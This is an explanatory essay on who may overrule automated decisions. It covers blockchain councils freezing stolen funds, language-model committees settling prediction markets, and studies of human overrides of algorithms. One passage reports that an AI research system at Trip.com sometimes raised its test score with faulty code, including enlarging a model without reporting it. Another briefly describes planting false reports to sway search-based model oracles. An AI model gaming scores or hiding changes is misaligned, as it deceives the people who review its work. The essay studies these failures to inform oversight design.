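Many blockchain users think a ledger is useful because nobody has to trust its operators. A bank can freeze an account or reverse a payment, so its customers depend on its judgement and on whoever can put pressure on it. A blockchain was supposed to replace that judgement with a rule that only the key holder can spend the coins. If nine people can set the rule aside, users are trusting those nine people, and might as well use a bank, which at least has a regulator. Bitcoinist quotes one critic of the April freeze as asking, "so a council can just freeze 30k eth and we're still calling this decentralized?"

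This argument applies even if the council's intervention was justified, because any intervention proves that the power exists. Anyone who wants a payment stopped, including a court, then knows whom to ask. In 2023 the English High Court ordered the company behind Oasis, an application for managing crypto loans, to use a flaw in its own code to recover assets from an earlier $320 million theft. In another English case, the owner of lost or stolen bitcoin claimed that Bitcoin's developers had a duty to help. Travers Smith, which acted in that case, says that such claims depend on how much control the developers have. Users of a network that nobody controls therefore have some protection, because there is nobody to sue.

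Arbitrum's experience supports much of this. Strangers claimed the ether through an American court 11 days after the freeze. The fear that one use would lead to another was also reasonable, since the second came about six months after the first. Several people on the forum had asked in April for published rules on when the council may act and who may request it, and a delegate was still asking for a standing policy during the May vote. The original justification also fit the October case a little less well. Binance had promised to cover its customers' losses, so the recovered tokens would mainly refill the company's reserves.

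The cases give less support to the claim that an overruled record has lost its purpose. In June 2016 a thief drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth $50–60 million, from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum. Most of the community adopted a version of the ledger in which the money was returned, and a minority kept the original record. The altered version is today's Ethereum, which has far more users than the unaltered one, Ethereum Classic. People may have stayed with Ethereum for its developers and applications and not because they approved of the transfer, but they clearly still found it useful after its record had been overruled once.

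The Arbitrum intervention caused no split, so anyone who objected could only sell or move to another network, whereas dissenters in 2016 could keep using the old record. This makes advance notice more important. The council's power was part of Arbitrum's design, but Travers Smith suspects that many users did not know about it.

### The case for correcting a theft

Those who defend intervention say that a signature proves only who holds a key, not who has a right to the money. When the Kelp thief received ether on Arbitrum, the ledger correctly recorded that his address held it, but not whether he had obtained it honestly. People write the software and choose which version to run, so on this view a community that can prevent a thief from keeping $71 million but declines has also made a choice. Green defended the council's decision on these grounds.

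The pattern of losses strengthens this argument. Elem and Talmon studied 705 incidents and found that the losses have a heavy tail with an exponent of about 1.33. In a Pareto distribution, the usual model for such tails, this would mean that the largest tenth of thefts cause about 56% of all losses:

0.1^(1 − 1/1.33) ≈ 0.56.

A community could therefore reserve its power to overrule the record for a few very large thefts and still deal with much of the damage. Using the power rarely would also limit, but not remove, its effect on trust. Elem and Talmon observe that communities demand intervention in a crisis but regard the same power as a back door afterward.

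Sui is the best case for correction by the community, because holders of nine tenths of the stake agreed. But votes there are weighted by stake, so a few large holders can outweigh thousands of small users. Osmosis is the weakest case, because its validators acted without asking anyone else. Beanstalk shows the danger of defining a community only by its votes, because the thief controlled the vote for as long as his loan lasted.

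Overrides can also harm innocent people. Travers Smith warns that investigators may trace stolen money to the wrong address, and that the address's owner might then have a claim against whoever received the money and possibly against the people who moved it. The risk grows if councils start to act on smaller thefts, where they have less time and weaker evidence. Such an error can still be corrected while the money is frozen, but perhaps not after it has been transferred.

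The dispute over the April ether suggests that the argument for correction is stronger for taking stolen coins from a thief than for deciding who should receive them. Hardly anyone claimed that the thief should keep the money, but once he had lost it, the holders of rsETH and North Korea's creditors both had a serious claim. Neither validators nor token holders are well placed to judge between them. A community can reasonably put stolen coins out of a thief's reach on fairly little evidence, provided it can still give them back. Deciding who should receive them requires evidence from all the claimants, which a court is better equipped to hear.

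## Committees of language models that settle prediction markets

A prediction market has to decide who gets paid every time one of its contracts ends. A typical contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so an oracle has to declare whether the event happened. If the oracle declares the wrong outcome, the market pays the traders who bet on that outcome, and the traders who were right lose their money.

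People still do most of the work of settling prediction markets when the outcome is unclear. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, has its own staff check each outcome against a source named in advance. Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, leaves disputes to a vote among outsiders. Researchers are now testing whether several language models could settle the easy questions and pass the rest to people, though the main difficulty is recognising which questions are easy.

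### A claim that stands unless someone objects

Polymarket uses UMA's optimistic oracle, which accepts a proposed outcome unless someone disputes it. According to Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, the person who proposes an outcome posts a bond, a deposit they risk losing if the outcome is wrong. A waiting period of two hours to two days follows. If nobody objects in that time, the market pays out.

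Anyone who objects must also post a bond. A dispute can escalate the question to the holders of UMA's token, who vote over 48 to 96 hours. They commit to their votes in secret and reveal them later, and those who vote with the minority pay a penalty.

The system therefore pays out if nobody disputes the proposal, which keeps it cheap to run. Kota puts the share of disputed proposals at about 1.5%. A Polymarket spokeswoman quoted in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* said only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a vote. Proceeding when nobody objects is more reasonable here than it was for Compound's timelock, where nobody recognised the faulty update during the wait. Traders about to lose money have a reason to check the claim. But a trader with $20 at stake has little reason to risk a bond, so small markets probably get less scrutiny.

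UMA also has a bot that uses language models to answer such questions for about half a cent each. Kota reports the bot's accuracy as about 90% in one passage and 78% in another. The bot can answer "too early" when it lacks evidence, and it compares its answers with live market prices.

### Three models and 1,189 questions

Kota's study, a Yale thesis from May 2026, tested whether a committee of models settles markets more accurately than one model. The questions came from KalshiBench, a collection of contracts that Kalshi had already settled. Kota kept only those that closed on or after 1 May 2025, so that the models were unlikely to have learned the answers in training. Accuracy here means agreement with Kalshi's own rulings. A program that always answered no would score 59%.

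The committee consisted of GPT-5 Nano (labeled GPT-4o in some of the thesis's tables), DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. For each question, all three models received the same set of up to ten sources from a search engine. Each model answered yes or no, rated its confidence from 0 to 1 and gave its reasons.

The best single model, DeepSeek, was right 82.42% of the time. A simple 2-of-3 majority reached 82.93%. Confidence-weighted voting, in which a very confident model can outvote two doubtful ones, reached 83.43%. It got 12 more answers right than DeepSeek (992 versus 980) but used three times as many model calls. Kota describes the improvement as statistically significant, but the paired tests in the thesis compare the committee methods with one another, not with DeepSeek.

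The results varied widely by subject. The committee was right on 92.9% of sports questions but only 58.0% of those about companies. In politics, the largest category, it scored 79.4%, against 76.2% for the best single model. On elections it did worse than the best single model, with 91.3% against 95.0%, a difference of only three questions out of 80. Kota found that sometimes one model was right and the other two outvoted it, as the frozen sensors outvoted the working one on flight 1829.

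### How much the errors overlap

If the models' errors were independent, the committee would do much better. Each model was wrong about 18% of the time, so the formula for a 2-of-3 vote predicts a failure rate of

3(0.18)² − 2(0.18)³ ≈ 8.6%,

or about 91% accuracy. The actual majority failed on 17% of questions, hardly less than a single model.

Kota measured how much the models' errors overlapped by marking each answer as right or wrong and correlating the results between models. A correlation of 0 would mean unrelated errors, and 1 would mean that two models failed on exactly the same questions. The three pairs had correlations between 0.529 and 0.689, with the highest between DeepSeek and Llama. Llama was wrong on about 19% of all questions, but on 77% of those that DeepSeek got wrong. All three models were wrong together on 114 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced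 about seven such cases.

The shared search results must explain some of this overlap, since the three models cannot find a fact missing from all ten sources. Kota gave them the same sources in order to compare their reasoning rather than their searches. A committee whose members searched separately would probably make fewer shared errors.

Language models share many errors even on tasks that need no search. Li and Hai tested 28 models on such tasks, including judging whether a program is correct or whether a given text supports a claim, and found an average correlation of about 0.6 between models from different families. This is the correlation between the hidden scores that their statistical model assumes behind each vote, which is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. The errors in Kota's committee therefore overlap more than those in Li and Hai's tests, although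 the two reported figures are similar.

### Why discussion did not help

Kota also let the models discuss each question. After answering independently, each model read the other two's answers and reasoning, without their names, and could then revise its own answer. Accuracy fell to 76.11%, lower than any of the three models achieved alone.

Kota's thesis blames "persuasive error propagation", in which a confident wrong argument can seem as good as a right one when the evidence is ambiguous, so a model that was right may change its answer. In earlier work that Kota cites, discussion raised accuracy in arithmetic from about 70% to 95%. An arithmetic argument can be checked line by line, which is also why the model that answered 13 in Ruan and colleagues' example could persuade one of the two that answered 17. An argument about what a news report implies is harder to check.

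This explanation is plausible, but Kota's figures give it little support. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of two correct answers, whereas the committee got about 81 fewer questions right than with independent voting. Subtracting the changes from the final scores shows that each model was right only 75–76% of the time before reading anything the others wrote, so most of the loss came before the discussion.

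A difference between the prompts may be responsible. In the discussion experiment, the first prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and told the models to use "only" the evidence provided. The prompt for independent voting did not include that restriction, which could have pushed the models towards "no" when the sources were incomplete. Kota did not test this, and describes the first round as identical to independent voting.

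Discussion did not settle disagreements well. The models initially disagreed on 187 questions, and only 54% of the final answers to these were right. GPT-5 Nano, whose errors overlapped least with the others', changed 26 right answers to wrong ones and only 16 wrong answers to right ones. This fits Kota's theory, although the numbers are small.

Discussion also removes a useful warning sign, which is disagreement between the models. On 58 of the 187 questions, the models agreed after reading each other's arguments, but they were right on only 57% of those questions. A system that refers a question to a person when the final votes differ would have settled all 58 without human review.

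### Which questions go to a person

Kota proposes that the system settle a question itself only if the three independent votes are unanimous and the models' average confidence is high. The threshold for high confidence is 0.91, the median for all the questions. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the thesis.

| Votes | Average confidence | Questions | Majority right | Majority wrong | Accuracy |
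|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | High | 563 | 551 | 12 | 97.9% |
| Unanimous | Low | 415 | 313 | 102 | 75.4% |
| Split | High | 46 | 26 | 20 | 56.5% |
| Split | Low | 165 | 96 | 69 | 58.2% |

Under this rule the system settles 563 questions, or 47% of them, with 97.87% accuracy. It passes the other 626 to people. On those, the majority would have been right in

(313 + 26 + 96) / 626 = 435 / 626 ≈ 69.5%

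of cases. Confidence-weighted voting gets six more right, which raises the figure to about 70%.

A person who receives these questions therefore has to be right more than 70% of the time to improve on the committee, and whether people are that accurate is a separate question. If h is their accuracy, the accuracy of the whole system is (551 + 626h) / 1,189. This is 83% when people are right 70% of the time, the same as leaving everything to the models. It rises to 94% when they are right 90% of the time and 99% when they are always right.

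Escalating more than half of all questions is expensive and can create a queue. Escalating only the 211 split votes would save money but let through 114 wrong answers instead of 12. To find the other 102, people have to check 415 unanimous answers, or about four for each error. If a check costs $20, finding one error costs about $80. That is little compared with the money in a large market, but the operators of a small market might reasonably accept the risk of leaving unanimous answers unchecked.

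The 97.87% accuracy is probably somewhat optimistic, because Kota chose the rule and measured its accuracy on the same questions. Many of the questions are also related, since the 1,189 come from only 703 markets. The share settled automatically is a poor measure of how hard the questions are, because a cutoff at the median confidence keeps that share from being much more than half. When Kota ranked the questions by agreement and confidence and settled the top 75%, accuracy was 90.12%.

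### Errors on which all the models agree

The 12 remaining errors never reach a person. Kota gives several examples of how models reached the same wrong answer. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in season 51 of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but all ten sources listed other hosts, so all three models answered no. Another was whether the S&P 500 share index would exceed 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the end of the year. It did, but the sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models again answered no. A third question concerned a budget law that would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but none confirmed that the bill had become law.

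In all three cases, the models treated the lack of a report as evidence that the event had not happened. A fourth model reading the same sources would probably have done the same. Kota suggests looking up prices in a financial database instead of searching the web, and letting models say when they cannot tell. The second change would turn some unanimous errors into abstentions, which the system could pass to a person.

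Checking a random sample of the automatic decisions would catch few of the errors. A 10% sample of the 563 would contain 56 questions and, on average, about one of the 12 errors. Sampling would help the operator notice a rising error rate, but it would not help most of the traders harmed by errors.

Manipulation could make the record much worse. Someone with a large bet could publish a false report where the search engine would find it, and all three models would read it. If the report changed two votes, the split would alert a person, but if it changed all three, the market would pay out based on the false report. Kota mentions this risk but did not test it.

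An optimistic oracle can stop such errors because it lets people outside the committee object. A market could have its models propose an answer, hold the payment for a day, and send the question to human arbitrators if someone disputes the answer. The traders who had bet on Glen Powell would have known that he had hosted the show, whatever the ten sources said. Allowing disputes seems a better safeguard than adding models, provided the traders have enough at stake to object in time.

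### Choosing a quorum when errors overlap

Kota's committee always needs two votes of three, but a designer can choose another quorum. Li and Hai's paper of July 2026 calculates which one causes the least expected loss, defined as

share of good proposals rejected + κ × share of bad proposals accepted.

The weight κ is the odds that a proposal is bad, multiplied by the ratio of the harm from accepting a bad proposal to the harm from rejecting a good one. If one proposal in 20 is bad, the odds are 1 to 19, so κ is 1 when accepting a bad proposal does 19 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

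Overlapping errors complicate the choice, especially if they overlap more on bad proposals than on good ones. In an extreme hypothetical case, each of three models independently approves 80% of good proposals. A quarter of the bad proposals are forgeries that fool all three models, and all three reject the rest. Good proposals receive three approvals 51% of the time and exactly two 38% of the time. Bad proposals receive three approvals 25% of the time and never exactly two. A proposal approved 2 to 1 is therefore certain to be good, but one approved unanimously may be a forgery. Li and Hai show that overlapping errors can make unanimous approval weaker evidence, though real committees are less extreme than this example.

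They tested their method on 174,384 votes about facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and common misconceptions. They used half of the items to estimate each model's error rates and the correlations between errors, chose a quorum for each committee, and measured the loss on the other half. Always using a majority gave an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the quorum by cost while assuming independent errors reduced it to 52.50, and including the correlations reduced it to 50.77. More than four fifths of the improvement came from considering the costs. Correlations still changed the choice of quorum in about 41% of cases, so they are worth measuring if a company already has records of its models' past errors.

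Running one model several times added almost nothing, because the repeated answers had a median correlation of 1.00. Using models from different developers is better, but the benefit is limited. For most of the correlations Li and Hai measured, if each model is right 80% of the time, the minimum error of a majority vote is between 21% and 90% of a single model's error. After controlling for model ability and task, they found no clear evidence that models from the same family shared more errors on bad proposals.

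In a prediction market, a wrong yes and a wrong no move the same amount of money, so the money at stake is a weak reason to require more votes for one answer than the other. Waiting usually does much less harm than either mistake. There is therefore good reason to require strong agreement for any automatic answer and otherwise wait for a person to decide, as Kota's rule does.

### Company announcements and search results

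Banks have tried a stricter arrangement, in which a person confirms every record. When a company takes a corporate action, such as splitting its shares or paying a dividend, banks and funds have to extract the dates and amounts from its announcement, often by hand. Chainlink, which supplies oracles, ran a trial with 24 financial institutions, including the interbank messaging network Swift and the securities depositories DTCC and Euroclear.

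Several language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read each announcement and filled in a standard form. The system compared their answers field by field, accepted a value once a set supermajority agreed, and stored the record as "unconfirmed". An authorised institution, such as a depository, then checked the record and signed it electronically, which changed its status to "confirmed" and released it to other institutions. If nobody signed, the record stayed unconfirmed, whereas UMA's system accepts a proposed answer if nobody disputes it.

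Chainlink claims that the models reached consensus on every event and that the records were 100% accurate. Its report describes the events tested only as "numerous" and gives neither the quorum nor the number of corrections the institutions made. How well the models did without help is also unclear, because the report credits the accuracy partly to the people who confirmed records and supplied missing data. The models also filled in securities' identification numbers that the announcements did not contain. A human check against an official register is most useful for these numbers, because several models can guess the same wrong one.

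The trial also seems to have left out some harder cases, such as share splits. Chainlink uses a share split to illustrate the process, but lists splits among the more complex events planned for the next phase.

*Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (Wu and Hsieh, 2026) describes a system at the travel company Trip.com in which language models help improve the program that ranks search results. The models propose changes, write the code and run the experiments. A committee of three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, votes on the two highest-stakes decisions, namely which idea to try next and whether to keep a change. If they disagree about the direction, a scientist reads their reasons and decides. Wu and Hsieh write that this happens in a small fraction of cases but give no figure.

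A wrong vote here mostly wastes computing time, because the next experiment can expose it and the team can restore the earlier version. A 2-of-3 vote is therefore more acceptable here than it would be for a payment. But the system occasionally wrote faulty code that improved the test score, for example by making the ranking model larger without reporting the change. Wu and Hsieh conclude that people still have to review the code. A scientist who looked only at split votes could miss such faults, since a better score pushes all three models toward approval.

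Neither project compared its committee with a single model doing the same work, so the projects show how people and models can share this work but not whether voting helped.

### When people settle the question

Kota's rule works only if a human can settle what the models cannot. Nobody seems to have publicly reversed a settlement by a committee of models, but UMA's human voters faced many disputes in 2025 and 2026. According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation carried by Mint, more than 1,150 Polymarket bets had led to disputes by May 2026, more than in all of 2025.

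One of the largest disputes was over a contract on whether Strategy, a company that holds a great deal of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but did not disclose the sale until 1 June. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* reports that traders challenged two proposals to settle the contract as "no", which sent the question to UMA's voters. The voters could choose "no", "yes" or "too early".

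Polymarket argued for "no" because nobody had confirmed the sale before the deadline. Frances reports in *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet* that Polymarket added a note saying so after the dispute had begun, and that several traders accused it of changing the rules after most bets had been placed. A note like this can decide a market as surely as an override, because it changes the question voters must answer.

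Polymarket's argument resembles the models' mistake about the S&P 500, where they also answered "no" because they had no report. The argument is more defensible if the contract requires confirmation by the deadline, but the printed question was only whether the company would sell. A language model cannot settle such a case reliably until someone decides whether the contract requires confirmation.

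The case also casts doubt on UMA's practice of checking its bot against market prices. After the dispute escalated, the price of "yes" fell below one cent even though the sale had taken place, because traders were betting on how the voters would rule. A price can therefore seem to confirm a wrong answer if traders expect the oracle to give it.

Disputes over wording can involve even more money. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a market that stalled because an interim agreement might not count as a "permanent" peace. In another case, traders disagreed about whether a truce between Israel and the Lebanese government was also a ceasefire with Hezbollah. UMA's voters decided that it was, with 87% of tokens in favour.

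A large majority of tokens does not necessarily mean that many people independently reached the same view. Mint reports that in most disputes the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes. The penalty for voting with the minority is meant to encourage correct answers, but it also gives voters a reason to guess what the largest holders will do. Voters debate cases openly on the chat service Discord, so their votes are not independent even though they are kept secret until the end.

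Some voters also bet on the markets they judge. Over one year, more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, involved at least one voter with money at stake. A former member of a voting committee defended the practice to the *Journal*, saying that voters without a stake spent "five minutes max" on research. Voters with a stake may do more research, but one who has bet on "yes" has a reason to look for arguments for "yes". UMA's foundation says it has seen no credible evidence of manipulation and blames the complaints on traders who lost. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports a lawsuit over the same issue, which alleges that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

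Polymarket has occasionally overruled UMA's token holders. It also plans to rely less on a single oracle. According to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026), Polymarket's new contracts can take answers from UMA, Chainlink and other sources, and new markets are tentatively due to switch to them on 2 November 2026. A price feed would have answered the S&P 500 question correctly, but it would not have settled the Strategy contract, where traders agreed that the company had sold bitcoin but disagreed about what the contract required.

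## Experiments on who should be allowed to overrule a decision

Kota's rule sends a prediction market's doubtful questions to people in the hope that they will do better than the models. Anyone who overrules automated decisions will correct some errors and introduce others. If all errors are equally serious, the power to overrule improves outcomes only when it corrects more errors than it introduces. Researchers have measured this balance for language models and for bail judges, and unrestricted overriding often made decisions worse.

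### Corrections and spoiled decisions

Let a be the share of decisions that the system gets right, f the share of its errors that a reviewer fixes, and s the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. Review then changes the accuracy by

(1 − a)f − as.

If a system is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who fixes 60% of its errors but overturns 3% of its correct decisions makes it less accurate. In 10,000 decisions, she fixes 120 of the 200 errors and overturns 294 of the 9,800 correct decisions, so accuracy falls by about 1.7 points. If she sees only cases in which the system is right 70% of the time, she fixes 1,800 errors in 10,000 cases and overturns 210 correct decisions, so accuracy on those cases rises by about 16 points, to 86%.

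This reviewer does more good than harm as long as the system's accuracy is below f/(f + s), about 95% here. That is a good reason to escalate only the decisions on which the models disagree. But questions that are hard for the system are often hard for people too, so she may fix fewer errors and spoil more correct decisions than usual on those decisions.

The balance also changes if the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. Even with the 98% system, the reviewer is worth having if each error she fixes would have done at least two and a half times as much harm as each error she introduces. A reactor operator who can easily start a trip but not easily block one meets this condition, because a needless trip does far less harm than a missed one.

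### Overruling only on proof

One way to protect correct decisions is to let the reviewer overrule only with proof that something is wrong. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, compared this restriction with letting the reviewer overrule freely. Two language models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, served as reviewers in place of people. Both are small enough to run on a single Apple computer.

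Each task offered seven options and imposed two duties. The higher-priority duty was to respect a fixed limit, and the other was to choose the best option within it. In the first domain, the options were policies at different points in an abstract space, and seven invented citizens each had a preferred point. The chosen policy had to lie within a set distance of one protected citizen's preferred point. Among the policies that met this limit, the best had the smallest total distance from all seven citizens' preferred points.

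Ali gave the reviewers three kinds of proposal for each of 96 tasks. One was correct, one broke the limit, and one respected the limit but was second-best. The reviewers filled in a form with the relevant figures and recommended an option. Under free override, any readable recommendation took effect. Under the restricted rule, which Ali calls an evidence gate, a recommendation took effect only if the form correctly showed that the proposal broke the limit and the replacement did not. A program checked the form against the task's data. Ali applied both rules to the same recommendations, so the differences in outcome came only from the rule.

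In the first domain, free override spoiled 85 of the 96 correct proposals for each model. The gate spoiled none by design, because a correct proposal breaks no limit. Restricting overrides prevented few improvements here, since reviewers with free override had changed only 2 (Qwen) and 6 (Mistral) of the second-best proposals to the best one.

The results favoured the gate less in the second domain, where the models chose among packages of public projects. The best package was the one with the greatest public benefit that stayed within a budget and served enough people from a protected group. The free reviewers spoiled fewer correct proposals than in the first domain and improved many more of the second-best ones.

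| Domain | Reviewer | Correct proposals spoiled by free override (of 96) | Second-best proposals made optimal by free override (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Qwen | 85 | 2 |
| Policies | Mistral | 85 | 6 |
| Public projects | Qwen | 57 | 49 |
| Public projects | Mistral | 39 | 84 |

The gate prevents the changes in both of the last two columns, so the better rule depends on how often the original proposals are right. Suppose no proposal breaks the limit and a share c of them is correct. For Qwen on the public projects, the gate gives the optimal result more often if 57c > 49(1 − c), so c must exceed 46%. For Mistral, c must exceed 68%. In the first domain, the thresholds are 2.3% for Qwen and 6.6% for Mistral.

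The gate is more attractive if breaking the limit is much worse than choosing a second-best option, because free reviewers sometimes replaced a permitted option with a forbidden one. Across the three kinds of proposal in the second domain, the gate raised the share of final choices that stayed within the limits by 28.5 percentage points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral.

The 85 spoiled proposals probably reflect these models and this task more than reviewers in general. When Ali had the models make their own proposals in the first domain, they usually chose the policy closest to the protected citizen instead of the best permitted one. The same tendency may have led them to replace correct proposals as reviewers. In an earlier test, only one policy was permitted, so favouring the protected citizen would lead to the right answer. Free override spoiled only 8 of 96 correct proposals for Qwen and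 5 for Mistral in that test, which fits this explanation.

The form had always asked reviewers for a recommendation, which may have encouraged changes. Ali therefore repeated the first domain with 48 tasks and let the reviewers retain, replace or escalate each proposal. Qwen retained all 48 correct proposals, but also all 48 second-best ones and 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones, three of which broke the limit. It also repaired 47 of the 48 violations and made 30 of the second-best proposals optimal. Neither model escalated any case, so a designer can't assume that a reviewer will escalate difficult decisions when given the option.

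An evidence gate can protect only written limits. In the payment example, a treasurer bound by one could stop a transfer to an account missing from the supplier register, but not a transfer to a registered account that a thief had taken over. She would still need the power to pause such a payment on suspicion.

### Judges who depart from an algorithm

Courts are a good place to measure how well people overrule an algorithm, because some have years of recorded decisions. In many American cities, an algorithm estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial and recommends release or detention, but a judge decides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of those to detain,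 and 18% overall.

Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But cases reached the judges more or less at random, and the most lenient judges released nearly everyone with a low risk score. Angelova and colleagues used the behaviour of defendants released by different judges to estimate how many defendants would have missed a court date or been arrested again if the algorithm alone had decided. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look worse just for releasing more people.

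On average, the judges' overrides raised this misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random. The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm.

The better judges were similar to the rest in experience, politics and demographics, and they overrode the algorithm about as often. They differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. After hearing that another defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction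 in misconduct.

A court that wanted to reserve overrides for its best judges would have to compare their past decisions with the algorithm's, because seniority would not identify them. The comparison takes many cases from each judge, and Angelova and colleagues left out judges with fewer than 100 cases. A blockchain's security council may intervene only a few times a year, which is too few to identify its best members this way.

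The judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant. People with better information may do better. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault caused an algorithm to show wrong risk scores. The call workers were less likely to follow the algorithm when its score was wrong.

Some overrides serve purposes other than prediction. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that a risk assessment in Virginia would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it. Judges often departed from it, which prevented some of this harm along with some of the tool's benefits. But they also gave Black defendants harsher sentences than other defendants with the same score. A study that measured only reoffending would count leniency towards a young person as a mistake whenever that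 person reoffended, even if the judge had a good reason for it.

The power to override an algorithm does not remove its influence. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. In contrast, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues in which giving judges a risk score had little overall effect on their decisions. Both results can be true if most cases are not close enough for a recommendation to change the outcome.

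### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. It lowers f, the share of errors that a reviewer fixes.

In a recent trial, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients with optional help from ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI and that about 70% consulted the model. Half received correct suggestions, and the other half received some suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9% for the group given correct suggestions and 73.3% for the group given some erroneous ones, an adjusted difference of 14 points.

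The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the difference may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. An experiment with 27 radiologists gives stronger evidence of harm, although its AI was simulated and was wrong unusually often. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed the radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, a drop that the loss of good advice alone could hardly explain.

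The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. An evidence gate could have a similar effect on human reviewers, which Ali's experiment could not detect. A reviewer who has to document a violation may let it pass, particularly near the end of a shift. The gate should therefore require only the paperwork needed to prove a violation.

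Some experiments have found the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice. This raises s, the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

The setting probably explains some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all had experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to check the advice. The three studies that did find automation bias among experts at familiar tasks had only weak evidence of it. An organisation therefore needs to measure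 f and s by testing its own reviewers on its own cases, with some deliberate errors mixed in, rather than take the values from somebody else's experiment.

### When several systems agree

A reviewer who sees three models give the same answer might reasonably hesitate to overrule them. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, measured this effect in experiments with 348 people in total. Participants predicted from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. They first gave their own answer, read advice from one, three or five simple AI models, each right 70% of the time, and then gave a final answer.

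With three advisers, participants who had disagreed with the majority gave in far more often when the panel was unanimous. They were also much less likely to keep a correct answer when the panel was wrong.

| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel's answer | Switched to a split panel's answer | Kept a correct answer against a unanimous wrong panel | Kept a correct answer against a split wrong panel |
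|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

Participants were also more willing to accept correct advice when it was unanimous, so deferring to unanimous advice did not make them less accurate overall. The danger is in errors that all the models share, because a system that escalates cases when its models disagree will miss them. Even if such a case reaches a person, the models' agreement makes an override less likely. Asking reviewers to decide first does not fully prevent this deference, since participants deferred even though they had committed to an answer before seeing the advice.

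Tsuchiya and Baba did not choose at random which cases would be unanimous, so those cases may have differed from the others in other ways. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, avoided this problem in an experiment with 240 people judging used-car prices. A single AI system combined an assessment of each car's photographs with one of its technical specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the system's final advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants still followed the advice more often when shown that the assessments agreed, but showing them that the assessments disagreed had no effect.

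These were two parts of one system, and independent systems might affect people differently. Agreement carries some information in most committees, so giving it some weight is reasonable. The lack of response to disagreement is more worrying, because a dissenting vote is supposed to alert the reviewer. Mishra and colleagues suggest telling people what disagreement means for reliability. In Kota's committee, for example, the screen could show that the majority was wrong in about 42% of split votes.

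### An approval step tested without people

System developers often test whether a human's refusal takes effect, but not whether the human refuses the right things. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, built a control layer that checks a robot's planned actions and can ask a person to approve the risky ones. In simulations of a workspace shared with people, the layer blocked every risky request that lacked approval. When the approval step was removed, all of these requests went ahead.

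However, the approvals were random signals. If each was equally likely to be a yes or a no, the system approved about half of the dangerous requests and refused about half of the harmless ones, yet still achieved a perfect score. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment tests the mechanism and that evaluating human judgement would require a study with real users. Such a study could present operators with a mix of known dangerous and harmless requests at a realistic pace and count how many of each they approve.

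### Oversight as a policy

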